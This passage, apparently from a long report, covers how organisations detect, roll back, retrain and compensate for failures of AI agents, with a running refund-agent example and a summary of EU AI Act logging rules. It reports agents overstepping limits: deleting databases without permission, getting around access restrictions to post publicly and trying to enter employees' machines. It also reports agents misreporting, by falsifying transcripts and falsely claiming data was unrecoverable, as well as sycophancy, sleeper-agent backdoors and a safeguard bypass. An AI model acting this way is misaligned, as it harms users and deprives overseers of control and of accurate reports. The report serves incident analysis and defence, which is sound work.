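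No agent in the 44 incidents effectively switched off a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That is probably right about these cases, but it cannot be extended to all incidents, because nobody could have listed a case in which the agent had erased its traces. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Participants could leave the project without public notice or have their non-public information removed. The finding is also dated, because in July agents were already falsifying parts of their transcripts, even if they had not managed to erase them.

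### How far the pattern holds

These cases suggest that the records were good enough to reconstruct events but did not lead to timely detection or notice. OpenAI and Anthropic established what their agents had done, often step by step. Their records were less useful for reconstructing motives and human decisions, such as the one on 27 June. The records were not good enough in the Canadian case, where nobody has established whose agents were responsible.

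The UK AI Security Institute found that agents went beyond the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unauthorised actions. Pignati (2026) reports in *Not an Isolated Case* that the institute noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems on 28 July and traced it to an agent within an hour. The agent had already been active for days, but the institute published its findings a week later. Pignati writes for a security vendor, so his claim about the one-hour trace needs some caution, but the dates of the agent's activity and the report come from the institute's own account and other published sources.

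Hugging Face's two days are another exception. A third, from 2025, involved deliberate misuse rather than misalignment. The AI Incident Database records that Anthropic identified a group, reportedly linked to the Chinese state, that was using Anthropic's coding agent for espionage. Anthropic blocked the group only after it had aimed at roughly 30 targets.

In the quicker cases, the warning often came from an agent's effect on a computer system, such as unusual traffic or suspicious data processing. Even OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from security tools, not from anyone reading transcripts. Network records are also smaller and easier to check automatically than transcripts that run to millions of tokens. They would help the refund company less, because a wrong refusal causes no unusual traffic.

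These figures can't show how often logs succeed, because the table includes only cases that left records and that somebody disclosed. We should therefore expect the known cases to have records good enough to reconstruct them. The effect on the delays is harder to judge. Companies may rarely publish cases that a monitor stopped within minutes, which would make the known delays look too long, but breaches that nobody has found yet would make them look too short.

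The number of undisclosed cases may be large. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report that AI companies had counted at least tens of thousands of incidents, most with no known harm outside the company. Without a shared definition, such a total might include anything from a harmless attempt to open a blocked web page to a real breach. In October, American security agencies proposed a voluntary definition of a "control incident", which covers significant actions that breach an agent's limits and that nobody told it to take. There is still no common international record of failures and near misses (Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*).

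The timing of the disclosures also suggests that the number of known cases depends on how hard companies look. Except for Hugging Face's announcement, every disclosure in the table came on or after 21 July, although some of the events were months older. Anthropic found its three breaches only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search, and it searched only the tests in which Claude could have reached the internet.

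## Can a misaligned model be returned to an earlier, better state?

Once the refund company knows that version 4.2 refuses valid claims, it can go back to version 4.1 if it kept a working copy and version 4.1 does not make the same mistake. OpenAI once rolled back a model in about a day. If no earlier version is good enough, someone has to train the model further to fix it, and it is much harder to show that the fix worked. Neither remedy repays customers the agent has already refused.

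### What the company can restore

An agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent as a model together with its prompts, memory, tools, governance constraints and the program that coordinates its steps. Many agents also have a safety filter, a separate program that blocks harmful requests or replies. The company can restore each of these parts separately if it has a saved copy.

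| Part | In the refund agent | What the company needs to restore it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) | The supplier's release of 18 March | Access to the supplier's previous release | The supplier has withdrawn it |
| System prompt and settings | Prompt no. 31, randomness 0.3 | The full text of prompt no. 30 and its settings | The old prompt mentions a refund policy that has since changed |
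| Safety filter | A program that screens customers' messages | The earlier filter and its threshold for blocking | The earlier filter misses newer tricks |
| Permissions | Refunds up to €200 | A record of the earlier limits and who granted them | An expired permission comes back into force |
| Stored memory | Notes that the agent keeps on each customer | A dated copy of the notes, or a version number on each one | Correct notes written since then disappear |

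The company can use the version identifiers in the log to work out when the fault began and which copies to look for, but the log does not contain the copies themselves. An entry that reads "prompt no. 30" is no help if somebody has overwritten the text of that prompt. If the log also holds the prompt's hash, the company can check whether a copy found on an employee's laptop matches the original, but it cannot recover the text from the hash alone.

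Restoring an earlier model does not by itself remove the notes that a later version saved. If version 4.2 wrote "claim late, 33 days" in the notes on the customer with the shoes, the restored version 4.1 will read that note when she complains in May and may refuse her again. The company could restore the notes as they stood on 3 April, but it would lose every correct note written since, such as a record that another customer has already returned a parcel. If each note carries the number of the version that wrote it, a program can set aside only the notes from version 4.2.

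Lonkar recommends that operators treat rollback as a tested recovery procedure, not as an informal instruction to put back the old prompt. The recovery package may include the earlier configuration, the tool versions, a list of the memory formats the old agent can read, and the steps for converting data back. The refund company could rehearse this before releasing version 4.2 by restoring version 4.1 on a test system and giving it the previous day's claims. If the payment service has changed in the meantime, version 4.1 might approve refunds that it cannot pay. The company should also save a full copy of version 4.2 before replacing it, because investigators may need it.

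### Finding the change that caused the fault

Of the 500 daily sessions about slow deliveries, the monitor flagged about 5 under the old version and 14 under the new one. Every log entry carries a version number, so the company can see that the rise began with version 4.2. But if that version introduced both a new model release from the supplier and a new prompt, the flag rate cannot show how much each contributed. To find out, the company can replay one day's 500 claims through all four combinations of old and new model and prompt, and count the wrong refusals.

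| | Prompt no. 30 | Prompt no. 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's previous release | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier's release of 18 March | 0 | 10 |

In this invented result, neither change causes harm alone, so the company could fix the fault by reversing either one. Reversing the prompt is easier because the company controls it and can replace it in minutes. If the new release had produced ten wrong refusals with each prompt, the company would have needed the supplier's previous release.

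A trial release, which engineers call a canary, limits the damage by giving the new version to only a few customers. Both versions run on the same days, so a sale or a holiday affects both. But a trial takes longer to find a rare fault. If 5 per cent of sessions go to version 4.2, the company needs 20 days to collect as many flags as it would get in one day of full release, and the agent wrongly refuses about ten customers in either case. The trial helps if the company is slow to react. If it takes 30 days to notice and act, a full release leads to 300 wrong refusals and the trial to 15.

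Lonkar adds that the operator should set the conditions for stopping a trial before it begins and name someone with the authority to stop it. The record should include hashes of both versions, the start and end times, the number of sessions, the alerts, and the reason for any rollback. The agent must not modify itself during the trial, because the operator would then be monitoring an agent it had not tested.

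### Testing an update before it replaces the old version

Lonkar's paper is mainly about agents that rewrite their own prompts and memories, and the evidence operators should require before making such a change permanent. The same test would work for the refund company's updates. The new version must improve on at least one chosen measure by a set minimum, and it must not fall by more than a set margin on any measure the company wants to protect. The test must use fresh cases that the new version has not been tuned to.

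An AI grader may also favour the new version's style, so Lonkar estimates how far the grader overstates the gain and subtracts that amount. For scores between 0 and 1, the smallest credible gain is

d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/e) / m)

Here d is the average gain the grader reports on n cases, w is its average overstatement, measured on m other cases that a more trustworthy method has also scored, and e is the accepted chance of error in each of the two estimates. The two square roots allow for the possibility that the chosen cases are unrepresentative. If the grader reports a gain of 0.30 and overstates gains by 0.10 on average, with 20,000 cases for each estimate and e at 0.5 per cent, the smallest credible gain is about 0.13.

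Lonkar tested the rule only in simulations, not on a real agent. In 27,000 simulated series of ten updates each, the rule never accepted a harmful update. When the grader was very generous, a version without the correction for the grader's overstatement accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series. But the correction failed in all 3,000 series of another simulation, in which Lonkar deliberately estimated the overstatement from unrepresentative cases.

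The test takes a lot of work and would probably have let version 4.2 through. To show reliably that a gain exceeds the minimum by 0.1, Lonkar's most favourable example needs 16,913 cases for the grader and 67,651 for checking the grader. At 200 seconds a session, a person would need about 3,800 hours to do the checking, or two years' work. A program that applied the delivery-date rule could do part of it much faster. But one wrong refusal in 10,000 sessions lowers the average score by only 0.0001, and even with 100,000 cases, the allowance for sampling error in the grader's sample alone is about a hundred times as large. Lonkar accepts that averages hide rare disasters and recommends separate limits for them. For the refund agent, such a limit might require human approval to refuse a claim made within 30 days of delivery.

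### Two reversals and a pause

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model sycophantic: it tried to please users, even by validating their doubts or urging impulsive actions. Before release, the results of OpenAI's prepared tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test measured it. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

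The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Restoring it took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, so some users had the update for about five days.

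User ratings probably contributed to the fault and helped to hide it. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals, and these ratings can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users then relied partly on the same ratings. OpenAI also suspects that several changes that each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the fault, as the model and the prompt did in the refund example. The previous version may also have had the problem, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the reversal, OpenAI also promised changes to its training methods and system prompts.

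In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought outdated instructions back into use. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. Staff experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three passages, one of which told Grok to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI then removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

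According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. The experiments support this only in part. The instructions set off the behaviour, but another model might have followed them without praising Hitler. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that by 15 July xAI had changed the prompt again, because Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Changing the prompt is quick, but it may only suppress a tendency that remains in the weights, and a later prompt could trigger it again.

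OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI paused in 2026. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack. It got around restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly on GitHub, because the benchmark's instructions asked for that. Returning to an earlier model would not have solved the problem. Earlier models stopped when they met such restrictions, but they were also less capable of long tasks, so OpenAI would have lost the ability the new model was meant to provide.

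OpenAI therefore suspended access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it, because a series of steps may be unacceptable even when each step looks harmless. Staff then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of those missed cases, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, which some readers might consider more severe.

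The replay was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access. It discovered the attack on Hugging Face the same day, so the report covers only part of what its models were doing.

### Repair by retraining

Further training may not repair a misaligned model. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agents", language models with a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, and found that safety training did not remove the behaviour. A refund agent with a similar fault might refuse valid claims only from customers who mention a lawyer. If no training example mentions a lawyer, training may not remove the fault, and tests that don't mention one won't detect it.

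Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tried a repair in which a model judges its own answers. Other researchers had found that training a model to cheat at coding tasks can make it behave unethically on unrelated subjects. Kolář has the model ask itself whether its motive, reasoning and result were ethical. When the answer is no, the method pairs the bad reply with an ethical alternative and trains the model to prefer the alternative. It minimises a combined loss, where a loss is a number that falls as the model improves:

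total loss = task loss + 0.1 × alignment loss

The small weight lets the model keep learning its task while the second term steers it away from bad replies. Kolář saved copies of a model at several stages of the harmful training and applied the repair to each, and every copy returned to good behaviour. But this was one small model, with 4 billion parameters, and one kind of harmful training. In a separate comparison of methods, a larger model's answers had an average alignment score of 91 out of 100 with the repair and 85 without it. That gap is hard to interpret because the judge sometimes gave 85 or 90 to harmless answers that it merely disagreed with.

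The repair failed on a sleeper agent while its hidden behaviour was dormant, because the model's answers were fine until the trigger appeared and it found nothing in them to correct. Once the trigger had set off the behaviour, the model identified it as misaligned and the training corrected it. Kolář also found that training on good answers alone did not work, so this kind of repair needs records of bad answers. The refund log can supply them if it holds the full text of the 300 wrong refusals and the company has found which refusals were wrong.

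Anthropic has run a larger test of repair by training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If training raises a model's honesty rate from 60 to 90 per cent, the method has achieved 30 of a possible 40 percentage points and scores 75 per cent. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so the combined score is zero if any one test shows no improvement.

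According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. The refund company should therefore not retrain its agent on slow deliveries alone and assume that it will handle other deadlines correctly.

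Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, before most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Curing one fault can worsen another, so they rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten. This is encouraging for recovery, but the model was unfinished and had not gone wrong in use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a supplier may well do. They also measured only some abilities, so a repair could have damaged others unnoticed. In an earlier project, *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent that retrains models and likewise reported fewer failures on known problems such as sycophancy and political bias.

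Developers usually have no ready-made test for a fault that appears only after release. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test, which is roughly what OpenAI did for its long-running model. The refund company could train on 200 of its 300 wrong refusals and keep the other 100 for checking. It would also need claims that the agent should refuse, because an agent that has learned to give refunds for late deliveries may start giving them for worn shoes.

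### When going back is not enough

The earlier version may have the same fault. Small losses can also add up over successive updates. If the company accepts any update that loses no more than one point out of 100, ten updates could make the model ten points worse, even though each passed its test. Lonkar proposes comparing every new version with a fixed reference version, and testing any replacement for that reference. The total loss then cannot exceed the sum of the losses the company has expressly allowed, as long as the tests are sound and always measure the same thing.

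Claude Fable 5 is a case in which older models had the same problem, although the problem was misuse, not misalignment. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the interruption followed US export controls. The government imposed them after Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, so moving customers to an older model would not have removed the ability. Anthropic trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

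A developer cannot withdraw model weights it has published. After the GPT-4o reversal, the Marketing AI Institute quoted a commentator, Roetzer, as saying that nobody can roll back an open-source model. That is true for the developer, which can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. A company that runs its own copy, however, can go back to an older model without relying on a supplier to keep it available. The refund company might recover faster with such a model, but another shop that had downloaded the same faulty version might never hear about the problem.

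An old version may also lack later security fixes. Suppose the company changed its prompt and filter on 20 April to stop customers from hiding commands to the agent in their messages. If it restores everything to the state of 3 April, those commands will work again. The company could instead restore only the instructions about deadlines and keep the rest, but that combination has never run and needs testing like any new version. Grok's trouble began when outdated instructions came back into a newer system.

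The company has to protect customers while it tests. If it switched the agent off, it would need almost 700 people working eight hours a day just to read the 100,000 daily sessions at 200 seconds each. It could instead withdraw the agent's permission to refuse claims about slow deliveries and pass those refusals to staff. Even if the agent tried to refuse all 500 such claims each day, reading them would take about 28 hours of staff time a day, or the work of four people.

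## Can what the system has already done be undone?

Going back to version 4.1 stops the new wrong refusals, but the customers whom version 4.2 wrongly refused still don't have their money. What the company can do for them depends on the kind of action. An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state exactly, as with an edited file that has a saved copy. It is compensable if a further action can make up for it at an acceptable cost, as when a shop refunds a wrong charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible. For example, nobody can make a stranger forget a secret that an agent disclosed, or give a patient a missed treatment at the time it was needed.

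*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes. The examples from the shop are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | The agent looks up an order |
| Restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | The agent writes a wrong private note about a customer |
| Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | The agent buys a return label that the shop can cancel for a small fee |
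| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent pays €850 instead of €85, and the customer has to agree to send the rest back |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | The agent emails one customer's home address to another |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An audit log may meet only the first. If the agent changes a customer's delivery address by mistake, the log may hold the old address, and the shop can put it back. But if the courier has already left the parcel at the wrong house, correcting the address does not bring the parcel back.

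They labelled 536 tools in this way. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 irreversible and 18 compensable. The labels are drafts written with AI help. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 labels, also with AI help. His ratings matched half of them, and he put 67 tools in a more severe class and 6 in a milder one. The figures also don't measure how often agents use each tool.

### Saved copies and later work

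A snapshot is a full copy of a file, database or system at one moment. Restoring it is the simplest way to undo a mistake, but it also erases any changes others have made since, as with the agent's notes on customers. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having a program edit small text files, adding a later edit by another writer, and then trying to undo the program's edit.

In all eight runs where another writer edited the file after the program did, restoring the whole snapshot erased that writer's work. A more cautious method restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since, which kept the later work but left the program's mistake in place. The best method compared the snapshot, the edited version and the current version, and removed only the program's changes. It succeeded in the four runs where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits changed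 the same line, so it left the file as it was for a person to settle the conflict.

In a similar but more worrying test on a database, the agent's tool added a table, and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery. These tests used a few files built for the purpose, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

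### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted his database without permission. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), citing Fortune, reports that the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and made up 4,000 user records. When Lemkin asked the agent whether he could get the data back, it told him he could not.

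That was false. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's spokesperson said that checkpoints, which are saved copies of the project, had reversed the deletion. He said the agent had hallucinated its answer, and that Replit now makes it search the company's documentation before replying. Huang writes that the agent created the fake records to cover the damage, but gives no evidence of its motive. The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up on data that still existed. A company should therefore have a person or a separate program check its backups, whatever the agent reports.

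The second case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old.

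Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* adds that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. Jer Crane, the founder, had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered, but the loss had already caused major problems for the rental companies.

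PocketOS failed the first two of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions. Its recent backups were stored inside what the agent deleted, and it could not restore the data without Railway. Most of the published details come from Crane, who blamed his suppliers. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. Some coverage called this a confession, but a log of which token the agent used and where the agent found it would be better evidence.

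### Undoing a series of actions

Database engineers have faced a similar problem. A long transaction can hold up others that need the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into short transactions and pairing them with compensating transactions. The database then guarantees that either all the short transactions succeed or compensating transactions make up for those that were completed.

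Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then finds that no rental car is available. A saga would cancel the hotel and then the flight, in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. These cancellations don't fully restore the original situation. The hotel may keep a fee, and the airline may have turned away another passenger before the seat became free again.

A programmer can write a saga only if the steps are known in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) solve this with a program that logs every tool call, with its inputs and result. If a step fails, the program tries again and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and calls the opposite of each completed action, using recorded details such as a flight's booking number. The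 developer can specify these opposites, or a language model can guess them.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with their version of the planning system in *SagaLLM* (2025) on simulated customer service tasks. An agent could succeed by finishing a task or by properly declining it.

| Tasks | Success, RAC | Success, SagaLLM | Time per task, RAC | Time per task, SagaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 97% | 97% | 50 seconds | 76 seconds |
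| Retail | 100% | 98% | 22 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Telecom | 99% | 100% | 58 seconds | 32 seconds |

In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. With one model, RAC left no stray bookings in two of three runs, but with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, it left some in all three. Agents without RAC failed the test every time. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but they give no reason to expect that a better model will make undoing reliable. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because its published code did not run until Perera and colleagues repaired it.

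RAC also makes the risky assumption that a tool has no side effects if it finds no opposite for it, so it would treat sending an email as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's program is safer because it treats an unknown tool as irreversible. STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system that repairs faults in cloud services, is stricter still. It rejects any action it cannot undo, and moves files to backup storage instead of deleting them. If a repair leaves the service worse, an "undo agent" reverses the steps one by one.

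In two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier repair agents. But it lets only one agent make changes at a time, and its designers acknowledge that actions involving outside services may need more than a simple undo. Tallam thinks current systems fall furthest short of his design on rollback, partly because several agents may be changing the same data at once.

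A compensating action can also go wrong. Suppose the shop sends a customer €85 and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the software tries again, she receives €170. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure on 12 tasks, using agents built on two small open models. Without a fault, the agents completed 84 per cent of runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47 per cent of the cases they could otherwise handle, and simply retrying duplicated the action in 53 per cent of trials.

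The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique reference that stays the same across every attempt at an action so that the service can recognise a repeat. With these keys, recovery rose from 65 to 100 per cent for wire transfers and from 40 to 100 per cent for subscription renewals. The keys work only if the service checks them, and only three of the 12 tasks used a service that did. The refund company could use the refused session's number as the key, after testing that its payment service rejects a second payment with the same number.

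### Approval and delay

A log entry written after an irreversible action can explain the harm but cannot help to undo it, so any check has to come between the agent's decision and its effect. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back irreversible actions, such as emails, until the whole group of steps has succeeded. In a test, the system stopped all 500 emails it should have stopped and sent all 500 valid ones. This works only if somebody has correctly labelled emails as irreversible and the agent cannot send them by another route.

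Holding actions back helps less with ordinary faults. On retail tasks where each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. A simpler method that restarts from a saved checkpoint finished 16, and the other methods finished at most two.

The other option is to have a person approve actions, but this takes too much staff time if the agent asks too often. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that asks before any action that is compensable or worse. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks where the researchers could identify it, compared with 18 for a simpler rule. But when they replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, the gate would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, the refund company would face 157,000 requests a day, which would take 437 hours of staff time at ten seconds each. People who approve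 that many requests soon stop reading them. The company would do better to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or hard to recover from, and to check the compensable ones afterwards.

Huang points out that approving each step may not help, because 47 harmless-looking steps can add up to a disaster that nobody approved. The person approving should therefore see the likely outcome as well as the command. The description "Delete the volume that holds all live bookings" would probably have made Crane stop and look. IT Brew quotes an adviser at the consultancy PwC who recommends leaving critical jobs such as deletions to an ordinary script, which can also write an "undo file" that records the original state.

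None of these systems would have detected the wrong refusal, because the agent made no call to the payment service. A gate on tool calls would have had nothing to stop, and a program like RAC would have found only an order lookup in the log, which needs no undoing. The company has to treat a refusal as an action. It could hold the flagged refusals about slow deliveries until somebody has read them. A hospital whose agent turns down requests for treatment should send those requests straight to a person, since a delay could itself do harm.

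### Finding and repaying the customers

Suppose the company restores version 4.1 on 16 April, after version 4.2 has run for twelve days, handled 1.2 million sessions and wrongly refused about 120 customers. At €85 each, it owes them about €10,200. The monitor has flagged about 12,100 sessions, including 108 of the wrong refusals. Reading them all would take 673 hours. Even at €20 an hour, that would cost more than the refunds, and about 12 customers would still get nothing because the monitor missed them.

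Searching by delivery date works much better, especially if the search includes only customers who wrote more than 30 days after ordering. If the agent's way of counting caused all the wrong refusals, the search finds all 120, including the 12 the monitor missed, though staff still have to separate out some correct refusals by hand.

| Task | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Find the sessions | Time and model version |
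| Recognise a wrong refusal | Outcome, date of the claim, order and delivery dates, policy in force |
| Reach the customer | Order number, which leads to the contact details |
| Work out the amount | Price, original payment and any refund since |
| Pay only once | A unique key for the repayment and the bank's ledger |
| Prove the repayment later | A link from the payment to the refused session |

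The log entry for the shoes covers the first two rows. For the others, the order number leads to records stored elsewhere, which the company must keep for as long as it keeps the log. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that anyone who finds a bad record can get a limited list of effects to correct. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback.

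*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports tests in which four updates to an agent for airline customers turned 20 results from success to failure and 18 from failure to success. The overall success rate barely changed, so an average would not identify the customers affected.

The company also has to decide who may repay the money. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling agents, treats a compensating action as a new action that needs its own authorisation. In the shoe customer's case, 38 days have passed since delivery by 16 April, so if the company invites her to claim again, version 4.1 will correctly refuse her under the policy. Somebody with the authority has to order the repayments and count the deadline from her first claim.

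### What the customers need besides the money

She may also have acted on the refusal. If she gave the shoes away, the company has to drop the condition that she return them. If she sold them for €30, a full refund leaves her €30 better off, but asking 120 customers for proof of such sales would probably cost more than it saves. If she asked her bank to reverse the card payment, she may already have the €85, and the company should check the ledger before it pays her again. If the missing €85 made her pay her electricity bill late, a refund does not cover the late fee. The log contains none of this, so the company has to ask her.

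Notifying customers is therefore the first part of the remedy. If she only sees an unexplained €85 on her bank statement, she won't know that she was right or that she can claim for other losses. The company should write to all 120 customers without waiting for complaints, since most of them probably accepted the refusal as final. The letter should explain in one sentence that the system mistakenly counted the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. If the company cannot identify everybody from its records, it can publish a notice inviting anyone refused since 4 April to write in.

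Correction means fixing what the company and others now believe about the customer. If version 4.2 saved a false note that she files claims late, staff should correct it. If the company passed the note to a fraud-screening firm, it should ask that firm to correct its copy too, or another shop might refuse her for the same reason. Staff can find these copies if the log records where each note went.

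When the mistake concerns a pair of shoes, compensation mostly makes up for it, because the customer mainly lost money. For a patient whom an agent wrongly refused a treatment, early notice may be the most useful part of the remedy and compensation the least, because another treatment may still work if she learns of the mistake in time. The company or hospital should therefore notify the patient as soon as it has good reason to believe that a refusal was wrong, even if it hasn't yet found the cause or worked out what it owes. The law may also require this.

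## What does the law require to be logged, reported and corrected?

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logging, reporting and correction, but it does not require the refund company to keep a log. Its logging duties cover only "high-risk" AI systems. These include uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. Neither annex covers shoe refunds, although tax or consumer law may still require the company to keep some records.

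An agent that decides on requests for treatment from a public health service would come under Annex III, which includes systems that decide who is entitled to public health care. Suppose a software firm starts selling such an agent in January 2028. Patients must request treatment within 30 days of receiving a doctor's referral. On 3 April the firm releases a new version, which counts the 30 days from the day the doctor wrote the referral. One patient's referral was written on 1 March and reached her on 10 March. She requests treatment on 5 April, 26 days after receiving it, but the agent counts 35 days and refuses. On 24 April an ambulance takes her to intensive care. The firm is the provider, the health service is the deployer, and a third company supplies the language model inside the agent.

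The example starts in 2028 because the EU postponed the high-risk rules shortly before most of them were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act, the delay is 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Most systems on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

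The duty to report serious incidents has a different start date, 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them, so the duty probably won't apply to any system before December 2027.

### Keeping the log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the log must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider and the deployer need for their own monitoring. The article lists no fields for the health agent, so whether the log records the day the patient received her referral depends on the provider's judgement and on technical standards that leave much of the choice to the provider.

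Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not record any input data when the system misses a match. An investigator could use such a log to examine a wrongful arrest, but might find nothing about a wanted person whom the camera failed to recognise.

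Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The health service might delete the entry of 5 April on 5 October 2028. If the patient's family complained in November, the entry would be gone, though an authority could decide that six months was too short for a system that refuses treatment. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so the authority could still read why the firm had chosen to log certain events long after the log entries were deleted.

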